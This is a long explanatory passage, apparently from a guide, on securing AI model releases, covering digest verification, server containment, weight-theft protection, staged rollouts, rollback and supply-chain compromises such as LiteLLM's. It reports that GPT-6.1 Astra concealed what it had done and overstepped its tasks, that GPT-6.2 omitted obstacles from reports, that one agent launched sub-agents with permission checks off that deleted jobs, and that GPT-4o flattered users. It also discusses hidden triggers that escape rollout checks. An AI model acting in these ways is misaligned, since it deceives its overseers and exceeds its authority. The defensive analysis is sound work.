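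At OpenAI, senior management has the final say on releases. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The group can recommend approving deployment, or ask for more tests or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Management can accept or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees management's decisions. *Update on safety and security practices* adds that management briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The people with the strongest commercial reasons to release can therefore reject the group's advice, and the committee depends at least partly on them for its information.

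### A release that OpenAI stopped

In 2026, OpenAI applied its checks before public release, because a model that can attack computer systems may do harm while only employees are using it. In August, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). People at OpenAI made this decision to fail closed without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. The company also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), followed by a period of restricted use before more employees could run Astra models as coding agents.

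OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name publicly.

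The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that this persistence is hard to balance against staying within limits. A gate that averaged all the scores might have let this improvement offset the loss. A separate pass mark for each property prevents that, although people still have to choose each mark.

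OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, in the week before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted. According to OpenAI's published findings, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may have reported much more honestly than the shelved GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard. Outsiders cannot tell which without both versions' scores on the same test and OpenAI's pass mark.

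## How should the serving system check, contain and protect the model?

The support team's release gate approves a digest, but customers get their replies from whatever file the inference server has loaded. Someone could replace or alter the model on its way from the registry to the server's graphics processor, as it crosses a network and passes through a disk and two kinds of memory. A stranger's request may also exploit a bug in the serving software, and a company with valuable weights has to guard against theft.

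### From the registry to graphics memory

Suppose the team runs its server on Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts containers on a cluster (a group of machines) and replaces containers that fail. The model reaches customers in four steps.

1. The release workflow sends the cluster a description of the server. It gives the container image that holds the serving software and the location of the model.
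2. An admission controller, a program that compares each description with the company's rules, accepts or rejects it.
3. The cluster chooses a machine, which downloads the image and the model.
4. The inference server reads the weights from disk into main memory and copies them to the graphics processor.

| Where the team can check | What it compares with the approved version | What can still go wrong |
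|---|---|---|
| Admission | The digest or signature given for the model | The machine downloads something else |
| Download | The bytes as they arrive | Someone changes the file on disk |
| Loading | The bytes as the server reads them | Someone changes the copy in memory |
| Graphics memory | The weights in the place where the processor uses them | Someone changes them later, or tampers with files that never go there, such as the chat template |

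An admission check takes little compute because the controller reads only a short text, and the controller can refuse a server before the server starts. But the controller never handles the model. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, this limitation matters less for container images, because the cluster's own software later fetches the image using the digest that the controller approved. Models usually arrive by another route. KServe, a widely used program for serving models on Kubernetes, starts a helper program before the server, and the helper downloads the model from a storage service or Hugging Face. The controller has already made its decision by then, so only the helper can compare the downloaded bytes with the approved digest.

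The description should identify the model by digest, not by tag, because people can move a tag such as "latest" or "production" from one version to another. If someone moves the tag on Tuesday, a server that started on Monday and one that the cluster adds on Wednesday will run different models with identical settings. An attacker who can move the tag can also replace the model without changing the description.

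Teams like tags because they are readable and allow a new version to be released without editing the settings. Teams can keep most of this convenience if the release workflow looks up the tag once, before the gate runs its checks, and writes the digest into the description. Having the admission controller look up the tag and verify the version it finds is not enough, because the helper may find a different version when it looks up the same tag a minute later.

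### The gap between checking a file and using it

A check applies to a file only as it was when the check ran. If the helper verifies the support model at 9:00:00 and the server opens it at 9:00:20, any program that can write to the folder can replace the file during those twenty seconds. Security engineers call this period the gap between time of check and time of use.

The helper and the server are in separate containers that share this folder, possibly with other containers, such as one that collects logs. KServe gives the server read-only access, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* points out that a malicious neighbouring container could still change the model, as could an employee who has permission to run commands inside the containers. The gap can also last much longer than twenty seconds. If the server crashes and restarts on its own, the helper does not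 run again, so the server may reload files that were last verified weeks earlier.

The team can narrow the gap by giving only the helper permission to write to the folder. It can also have the server compute the digest from the bytes it reads and then use that same copy in memory. A script that verifies a file and then reopens it by name leaves the gap open. Some servers, including llama.cpp by default, map the file into memory, so the operating system fetches parts of it from disk as the program needs them. With these servers, the file has to stay unchangeable while the server runs.

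### What verification costs in Kubernetes

The same study, published in July 2026, measured how long models take to reach a server and how much time verification adds. Its author, Georgii Kliukovkin, contributes code to KServe and added a way to deliver a model as a container image, which the cluster attaches to the server as a read-only folder. The cluster's own software downloads the image and keeps a copy on the machine. The model's digest can appear where an admission controller could check it, but today's controllers need custom settings to find it.

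Kliukovkin compared this method with the helper's ordinary download and with an older method that runs the model's image in its own container beside the server. He used one rented machine with eight virtual processors, 32 gigabytes of memory and a fairly slow disk, and kept the registry and the storage service on the same machine so that internet delays would not affect the results. The test files held a tiny real model padded with random bytes to 2, 14 or 140 gigabytes. The largest is the size of a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. For that size, the table gives the median time over five runs from starting the server to its first answer.

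| How the 140-gigabyte model arrives | First start on a machine | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Image attached as a folder | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Image in its own container | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
| Helper downloads from storage | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

The first start takes about twice as long with an image as with the helper, because the machine writes the download to disk and then unpacks it into a second copy. On later starts, the machine can reuse the unpacked model, while the helper downloads everything again each time. A company that often adds servers during busy hours therefore has a commercial reason to choose images, which also allow an admission check.

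For models that still arrive through the helper, Kliukovkin measured the time added by computing a digest during the download or after it. For a 140-gigabyte download that took 37 minutes, computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1%. Computing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the file was too large to stay in memory and the machine had to read it from disk again. For a 14-gigabyte download, computing it afterwards added 7%.

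The slow disk makes the 0.1% figure look better than it would on faster equipment. One processor core can compute a digest faster than this disk could deliver data, but it might not keep up with a fast storage network. A faster system would need to split the work among several cores, as Meiklejohn and colleagues did. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to verify a signature. He also tested code he had partly written himself, although he has published the scripts and data so that others can repeat the work.

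Verification in the helper is still a proposal to KServe's developers. The proposal would let a company enforce the check, so that the server would not start if the digest were wrong, the signature missing or the verifier broken. An attacker who controlled the storage could then keep the server from starting, but could not make it serve a different model. The other setting would only warn, and Kliukovkin considers it a temporary aid for companies that have not yet signed their existing models.

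A valid signature also doesn't prove that a model is the right version. Suppose the support company withdraws a model that reveals account numbers. Its signature remains valid, so an attacker who controls the storage could put the old model back. Under the proposal, the helper therefore checks the signer, the model's name and, where available, its version. If the team specifies an exact digest, an older version fails the check.

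### Checking the weights in graphics memory

Some large systems send weights directly from storage to the graphics processor, which saves time but leaves no copy in main memory for an ordinary program to check. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) moved the check to the graphics processor in *Sentry*. They assume that an attacker may alter the model at any point before it reaches graphics memory, but that the machine running the check is secure.

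Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of small units on the processor compute the blocks' digests at the same time. Sentry then combines the digests into one with a Merkle tree, as Sigstore's log does. PyTorch scatters a model's layers around graphics memory, so the fastest version of Sentry keeps a table of their locations and reads each layer in place. A simpler version first copies all the layers into one place, which takes as much extra memory as the model itself. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, the copy took up 8.6 gigabytes, while the table method needed 54 megabytes.

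Gan and Ghodsi tested image and language models on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as conventional hashing on the main processor. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, the most common digest method, because modern main processors have special instructions for it. Conventional hashing of GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds, which a 269-fold gain would cut to about a tenth of a second. Signing the result added about nine milliseconds.

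The comparison favours Sentry because the conventional program processed each model sequentially on one core. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues reached by splitting the work, a model the size of GPT2-XL would take less than half a second. The tests also ran with data still passing through main memory, so they did not measure the benefit for systems that bypass it. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has about a fifth as many weights as Qwen3-8B.

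If a server quantizes the weights as it loads them or divides each layer among several processors, the bytes in graphics memory no longer match what the publisher signed. Sentry's model digest also covers only weights, so the tokenizer and the chat template need a separate check. The support team would gain little from Sentry, because its server already reads the model through main memory and can compute the digest there.

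Sentry can also check training data as it arrives. Training programs shuffle their examples, which would change an ordinary digest of the whole dataset. Sentry instead computes a digest for each example and adds the digests together, dropping anything that overflows. For example, digests of 7, 5 and 9 add up to 21 in any order, which becomes 5 on a scale that restarts at 16. In a test with small batches of images, checking the data took 13% of the time spent preparing it, compared with 41% when the main processor did the work.

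### Containing the server

A server that loaded the right model can still have a flaw that lets a visitor run commands on it. The team should assume that someone will eventually exploit such a flaw, and limit what they could then do.

- The server process should run as an ordinary user without administrator rights, so that an intruder cannot change the operating system or easily reach other containers on the machine.
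- The model, the program and the settings should be read-only, apart from a temporary folder that the cluster deletes at each restart. An intruder then cannot alter the weights on disk or leave behind a program that survives the restart.
- The server should be able to answer requests but not open new connections, except to a few internal services such as the log collector. This makes it harder to download attack tools or send out the model. It does not stop an intruder from hiding data in the replies.
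- The helper that downloads the model needs a credential that can read one registry entry, and the server needs none. Kubernetes gives containers a credential for the cluster itself by default, which the team should turn off for a server that has no use for it.
- Every management interface needs a login. Besides the address that receives customers' requests, an inference server may have others for loading models, reading statistics or coordinating several machines. Engineers tend to leave these open because only colleagues are supposed to reach them.

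Two flaws from 2025 show why the last point matters and why a login alone is not enough. One, CVE-2025-32444, was in vLLM, a popular open-source inference server. Companies that run a large model across several machines can use an add-on called Mooncake to pass intermediate results between them. The add-on accepted these results as pickle data, without a login, on every network connection the machine had. Anyone who could reach it could send a pickle that ran commands. The flaw received the highest severity score, and vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.8.5. A team that refused every pickle model could still have been vulnerable, because the malicious pickle arrived over the network and not in a model file.

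The other flaw was a chain of errors in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, which the security company Wiz disclosed in August 2025. Triton uses a private area of memory to exchange data with the part that runs Python models. An oversized request produced an error message that included the name of this area. Triton also has a public feature that lets customers' programs share memory with the server, and it did not check whether the area a customer named was private. An attacker could submit the name from the error message, read and change the private data, and use that access to take control of the server. NVIDIA fixed the errors in version 25.07.

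The attacker in the Triton case needed no login and used the same interface as ordinary customers, so a team could not have closed that interface without stopping the service. An intruder would have had the rights of the Triton process and could have read the loaded model and changed its replies. The limits on files, credentials and outbound connections would have made it harder for the intruder to go further. They also give the team more time to install the update, though it still has to do so promptly.

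### Keeping the weights from being stolen

A thief would gain little from the support company's weights except traces of customers' requests. A frontier developer has much more to lose. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND cites an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, and notes that a thief with the weights could run a model cheaply and without restrictions or monitoring.

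Every copy of the weights is a separate target, so protecting one copy does not protect another that a researcher made and forgot. RAND therefore recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

How many people should have access is more controversial. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Giving most staff only indirect access, as Booth and colleagues also recommend, would resolve much of the disagreement.

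A system can require a second person's approval for the few tasks that need direct access. Anthropic called for this in 2023 and described a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems.

Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or an intercepted connection. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who controls the server can read them. Trusted hardware reduces this risk by letting the company release the decryption key only to a protected area that is running approved software. KServe already lets its helper decrypt models inside such an area. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on trusted hardware as the next step, though they considered it unready for production in mid-2024. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail can defeat trusted hardware, so the building still needs guards.

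### How long a theft would take

A large model takes time to move, which helps the defender. Sending one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days.

| What the thief sends | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of one terabyte | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| The same weights, quantized to a quarter of the size | 2.3 days | 33 minutes |
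| Qwen3-8B, 16 gigabytes | 3.6 hours | 2 minutes |

A limit on outbound data therefore helps a frontier developer far more than it helps the support team. It only delays the theft, so someone has to notice the unusual traffic and stop it within those nine days. The limit has to apply to the combined traffic leaving the protected environment, because a thief with ten machines, each allowed 10 megabits per second, would need less than one day.

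Normal traffic complicates such limits. If a popular service sends out a million tokens per second and each takes about four bytes, its replies alone use 32 megabits per second. A total limit of 10 megabits per second would shut the service down, and a higher limit for replies would let a thief take data out faster if it can be disguised as replies. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful with little effect on legitimate work and others calling them both ineffective and harmful. They may partly have had different systems in mind, since a research cluster sends out much less data than a public service.

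In May 2025 Anthropic said that it had set preliminary limits of this kind and expected to lower them over time, until a thief could hardly finish stealing the model before someone noticed. It also found it useful that setting the limits required its staff to work out which data was leaving its systems and why.

Limits on data rate do not protect secrets short enough to share in a conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model. A person may be able to pass on those techniques after glancing at a screen.

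### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND defined five levels of protection according to which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, a log of who used them |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a managed store |
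| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted programs for access, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Output limits built into hardware, trusted hardware, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

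RAND based the levels on the literature and interviews with 32 experts, not on tests of whether systems with these measures resist attack. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. At one extreme, some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone; at the other, some thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for SL5.

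The security levels cover only theft. A system could keep its weights secret at SL4 and still serve an altered version, so it would also need the digest checks.

### What frontier developers say they do

In 2025 Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its August 2026 risk report lists ten controls for protecting model weights, according to a security blogger's summary (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). They include limits on outbound data, approval by two people, an allowlist of programs that may run, physical security keys, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. The public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten and does not identify which six.

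Anthropic says this protection does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. By RAND's definitions, that would put Anthropic below SL4 and perhaps below SL3, which covers insiders. The company also expects weight theft to become more tempting as it blocks other ways to copy a model, such as training another model on its answers.

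Outside reviewers have published checks on very little of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an external review of the risk reports but had not done so by August 2026. The testing organisation METR has reviewed part of the February report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers automated research, not weight security. Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to publish security plans and grade its own progress, but Anthropic describes these plans as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

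*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by an outside critic, argues that the company may not meet even its stated standard. Anthropic has promised to resist corporate spies, including those at the companies that rent it computers, but the post argues that model weights can be no safer than the data centres that hold them. The post does not test this argument, and nobody has shown that such spies have stolen the weights. Still, a developer that rents its machines depends on another company's staff, and trusted hardware removes only part of that dependence.

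Two incidents in the August report show how gaps appear around controls that work as designed. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use several models without permission. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. They did not need the model's weights to use it, and according to The Next Web, nobody took any weights.

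In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. rud.is reports that no monitoring covered these agents and that staff found out only because the jobs were missing. The agents are not known to have touched any weights, but rules about which people may access a sensitive cluster now also have to cover the software that acts for them.

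OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published security standards. In 2024 OpenAI described its research systems, which required several people to approve access to sensitive resources and restricted outbound connections. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for layered defences and independent security audits for models with high-risk capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra over security. This shows that it was willing to stop work, but not how well its requirements protect the weights.

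Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are targets for models that reach certain capabilities, so they don't show outsiders which controls protect Google's weights today.

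## How should a new version be introduced, watched and withdrawn?

A new version can give customers bad answers even if the server loads exactly the approved file and keeps intruders out. The tests before release use requests that the support team collected or invented, so they won't cover everything customers ask. To limit the harm, the team can send customer requests to the new version in stages and keep the old version ready to take over.

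In shadow running, the new version drafts a reply to each real request, but employees see only the old version's draft. In a staged rollout, which engineers often call a canary release, employees use the new version's drafts for a small share of requests, and the team raises the share if the measurements stay good.

| Stage | What the team measures | Who or what decides to widen |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Crashes, response time, cost, and the accuracy of a sample that people read | Software checks the limits, and an engineer starts the rollout |
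| Staged rollout, 5% and then 25% of requests | The same, plus discarded drafts and customer complaints | Software can allow the move to 25%, but the head of customer support approves full release |
| Full release | The same, plus slow signals such as disputed refunds | Nothing is left to widen, but software or staff can still roll back |

Shadow running tests the new version on real questions without putting any customer at risk. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that over 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning had shadow testing in 2025. However, the method requires running a second copy of the model, and it can't show how a conversation with the new version would go, because customers respond only to the old version's replies.

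During shadow running, a model that can act, for example by issuing refunds, must only record the action it would have taken. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests shadow running or human approval for agents that can change records. For an agent that only reads and summarises, it may be enough to test the new version on a small share of live traffic.

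During a staged rollout, the team should compare the old and new versions over the same hours. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns against comparing the periods before and after a change, because customers behave differently on different days. The team also has to count failures separately for each version. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so it adds one percentage point to the overall failure rate, which may look like ordinary noise.

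Crashes and failed requests show up quickly enough to measure in the small early stage, but subtler measures need more traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) proposes sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a changed prompt and watching for 24 to 48 hours. The support team would need to watch for at least a week if its weekend customers ask about different things than its weekday customers do.

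Before the rollout starts, the team should write down which results will stop it and name someone with the authority to stop it. Software can act on clear signals. Uber's platform returns to the last good version when error rates, response times or processor use cross set limits. Spinnaker, an open-source release tool, combines several measures into a score, and its *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and adjusting it by experiment. As with the release gate, the support team should keep a separate limit for replies that reveal customers' details.

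### What a small trial can detect

Suppose the company receives 20,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them, or 1,000, to the new version. It counts each draft that an employee discards as a failure. The old version fails 1% of the time, so the team would expect 10 failures a day from an equally good new version and 20 from one that fails 2% of the time.

The actual number of failures varies by chance, so the team has to choose how many will trigger an alarm. If requests fail independently with probability p, the chance of exactly k failures in n requests is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests from n. Each figure below is the sum of these chances for every k at or above the alarm level.

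| Requests | Failures that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at a 1% failure rate | Chance of catching a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.3% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 8% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 75 | 0.05% | Over 99% |

An alarm at 20 failures would wrongly stop a good version only about once in 300 rollouts, but it would miss a doubled failure rate almost half the time. An alarm at 15 would catch most versions with a doubled failure rate, but it would also stop one good version in twelve. The team can avoid both problems if it can wait five days for 5,000 requests.

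False alarms add up when the team watches many measures. With 12 independent measures, each with an 8% chance of a false alarm, nearly two-thirds of good versions would set off at least one. Google recommends using perhaps no more than a dozen measures and warns that staff may ignore or disable a noisy system. Detecting small changes also takes much more traffic. In 2018 Uber calculated that it needed about 18,000 users across both groups to rule out a 3% worsening in one measure with 90% confidence.

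Suppose the model has a hidden behaviour that one request in ten million triggers. The chance of seeing it in 100,000 trial requests is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the team would need about 30 million requests, which would take 82 years at 1,000 a day. These estimates are optimistic if an attacker planted the behaviour, because the attacker chooses the trigger and can avoid using it until after full release. If the trigger appeared during the trial, a single reply with a fraudulent refund link would add at most one failure to the count.

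Staged rollout therefore seldom finds planted faults, but it does find common ones, which are still worth catching. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That figure is the company's own and covers software in general.

A fault may affect few requests at first and many more later. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this routing error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic normally tries changes on small groups first, but its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often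 recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Trials also delay improvements. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that retrains a model when its data changes and puts each new version through a two-stage trial. When retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, the system did better without the trial on 11 of 13 data streams. But the experiment counted every wrong prediction equally. For the support company, a leaked account number does far more harm than a clumsy sentence, so the result is a weak argument for skipping the trial.

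### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the order of the rollback comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

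| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its system prompt late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and OpenAI expects to finish with paying users later that day |

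OpenAI had tested the update before release and tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery. It launched the update because of the users' positive reactions and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

One change in the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's trials use the same kind of ratings as evidence, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well in them. The support team could make a similar mistake by counting only discarded drafts, because a hurried employee may keep a draft that promises a refund too readily. A supervisor should also read a random sample of drafts and be able to stop the rollout on judgement alone. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such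 concerns even when the measurements look good.

People also have to decide which losses they will accept in a new version. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed the model in the free version of ChatGPT to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new model made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. An automatic rule against any loss of accuracy would have blocked the update.

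### Making rollback work

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version. The support team needs to keep the previous version's whole configuration, including the weights, tokenizer, chat template, prompts, server settings and container image. If the new version changed the template and the team restored only the old weights, the model might receive text in a layout it wasn't trained on. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore treats the whole configuration as the unit of rollback.

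Sometimes only the prompt needs to be rolled back, so keeping old versions of the weights alone is not enough. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt for Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

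A change in data format can also prevent a rollback. If the new version saves conversation summaries in a new format, the old version may not be able to read them. The team can update the old version to read both formats before the rollout begins.

The team should keep the old version on the serving machines so that it can start quickly without being downloaded again. Some companies keep two complete systems running and switch traffic between them. This makes rollback a simple routing change, but it takes twice as many machines.

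*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends full deployment only after the team has tested rollback and monitoring. The support team could rehearse by switching back to the old version during each staged rollout, timing the switch and checking the replies. Without this rehearsal, the team may discover during an emergency that the old version's storage credential has expired. Rollback cannot undo refunds that a model has already issued, so the team also needs a record of the model's actions and a way to correct them.

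A rollback can bring back a known flaw. Suppose the team withdrew version 6 for revealing account numbers, and version 7 now fails. A command that restores "the previous version" would bring back version 6, whose signature is still valid. The registry should mark version 6 as withdrawn, and the server should refuse to load any model with its digest. Rolling back the container image carries the same risk, because an old image may contain an inference server with a security hole that the team has since fixed. The team should therefore combine the last good model with the patched server and test the combination before a rollback is needed.

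Automatic retraining can recreate the fault if the new training data is corrupt. After a rollback caused by corrupt data, Sadeghian and colleagues' system blocks retraining until the data recovers or a long time limit passes. After a rollback for poor quality, the system also blocks retraining, but it can override the block if performance becomes bad enough.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

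OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. Qwen can't do the same with weights it has published. It could delete its repository, publish a warning and ask other hubs to remove their copies, but the copies users had already downloaded would still work, because each one is complete and runs without contacting Qwen.

Blocking the original model's digest would not stop modified copies, because any fine-tuned or quantized version has a different digest. A publisher can reduce the risk by offering a model through its own service for a few weeks before releasing the weights. This lets it correct common faults while it still controls every copy, though a planted trigger could easily stay hidden.

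The support team's stored copy of Qwen3-8B would still pass its digest check if the publisher withdrew the model, so someone has to follow the publisher's notices and add withdrawn digests to the company's block list.

### Responding to a suspected compromise

If the team suspects that an attacker has altered a model or the pipeline, it should work through the following steps in order.

| Step | What the support team does | What software can do |
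|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the release | Freeze the rollout, the registry and automatic retraining, and take the suspect version out of service | All of it after a clear alarm, but people decide in doubtful cases |
| 2. Identify affected digests | List every model and container image that came from the suspect file or runner | Search the provenance records, once people have estimated when the attack began |
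| 3. Find where they run | Check servers, caches, laptops and other departments | Search the systems that report what they have loaded, but not forgotten copies |
| 4. Revoke credentials | Cancel every credential that the affected jobs or servers could read | Cancel them and test that they no longer work, once people have confirmed the list |
| 5. Rebuild from a trusted state | Use clean machines and inputs from before the attack, then repeat the release checks | Run the build and the tests, but people choose the trusted state |
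| 6. Notify users | Say which versions are affected, since when, and what to do | Send the message, but people decide what it says |

When the team stops the release, it should save the logs and a copy of the suspect files before the build service deletes the runner. The previous version is a safe replacement only if the team built it before the attack. If nobody knows when the attack began, employees may have to write the replies themselves for a while.

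Bills of materials and logs make it easier to find affected systems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy with each use. With those records, the support team could also find the customers who received replies from the suspect version.

If the attacker is still active, the team should revoke publishing credentials immediately, even if it has not yet found every affected server. It also has to test that the old credentials no longer work, because unrevoked credentials contributed to the attacks on Cline and LiteLLM.

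Users may need a warning before the investigation is complete, especially if they can protect themselves by switching a model off. In 2025, Anthropic told users it was investigating faults before it had identified every affected model. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company added Opus 3 to the notice on 12 September and published its full explanation five days later. After an attack, the notice should also list the digests of the malicious files.

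## Why did a hardened release pipeline publish malware?

The developers of LiteLLM had to respond to a compromise twice in 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source library and server that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported that it had more than 95 million monthly downloads in March. LiteLLM often holds a company's keys for all these models, so malware inside it can reach valuable credentials.

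In March, attackers stole a publishing token and uploaded malware without going through the project's release pipeline. The developers then rebuilt the pipeline with stronger controls. In October, an unknown attacker took over the rebuilt pipeline and used it to publish malware with the project's genuine signature.

### March: a scanner exposes the publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, an Aqua Security program that searches software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy in their builds, where it may be able to read credentials. Aqua had disclosed an earlier attack on Trivy on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days. According to Aqua's statement in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), an attacker with one token that still worked could have stolen the new credentials during those days.

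On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used an Aqua service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the malicious version also reached 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made build step that runs the scanner. A project that used one of those tags could therefore run the malware without changing its own settings.

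LiteLLM's build ran the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name two other causes. All build steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a hosted build service, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials. Trivy only needed to read code, but it could also read the PyPI token. Pinning Trivy to a known digest would have kept the malicious version out. Separate environments would have protected the token even if the malicious version had run.

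On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware disrupted his own computer. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies and did not use the malicious packages.

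### What LiteLLM hardened

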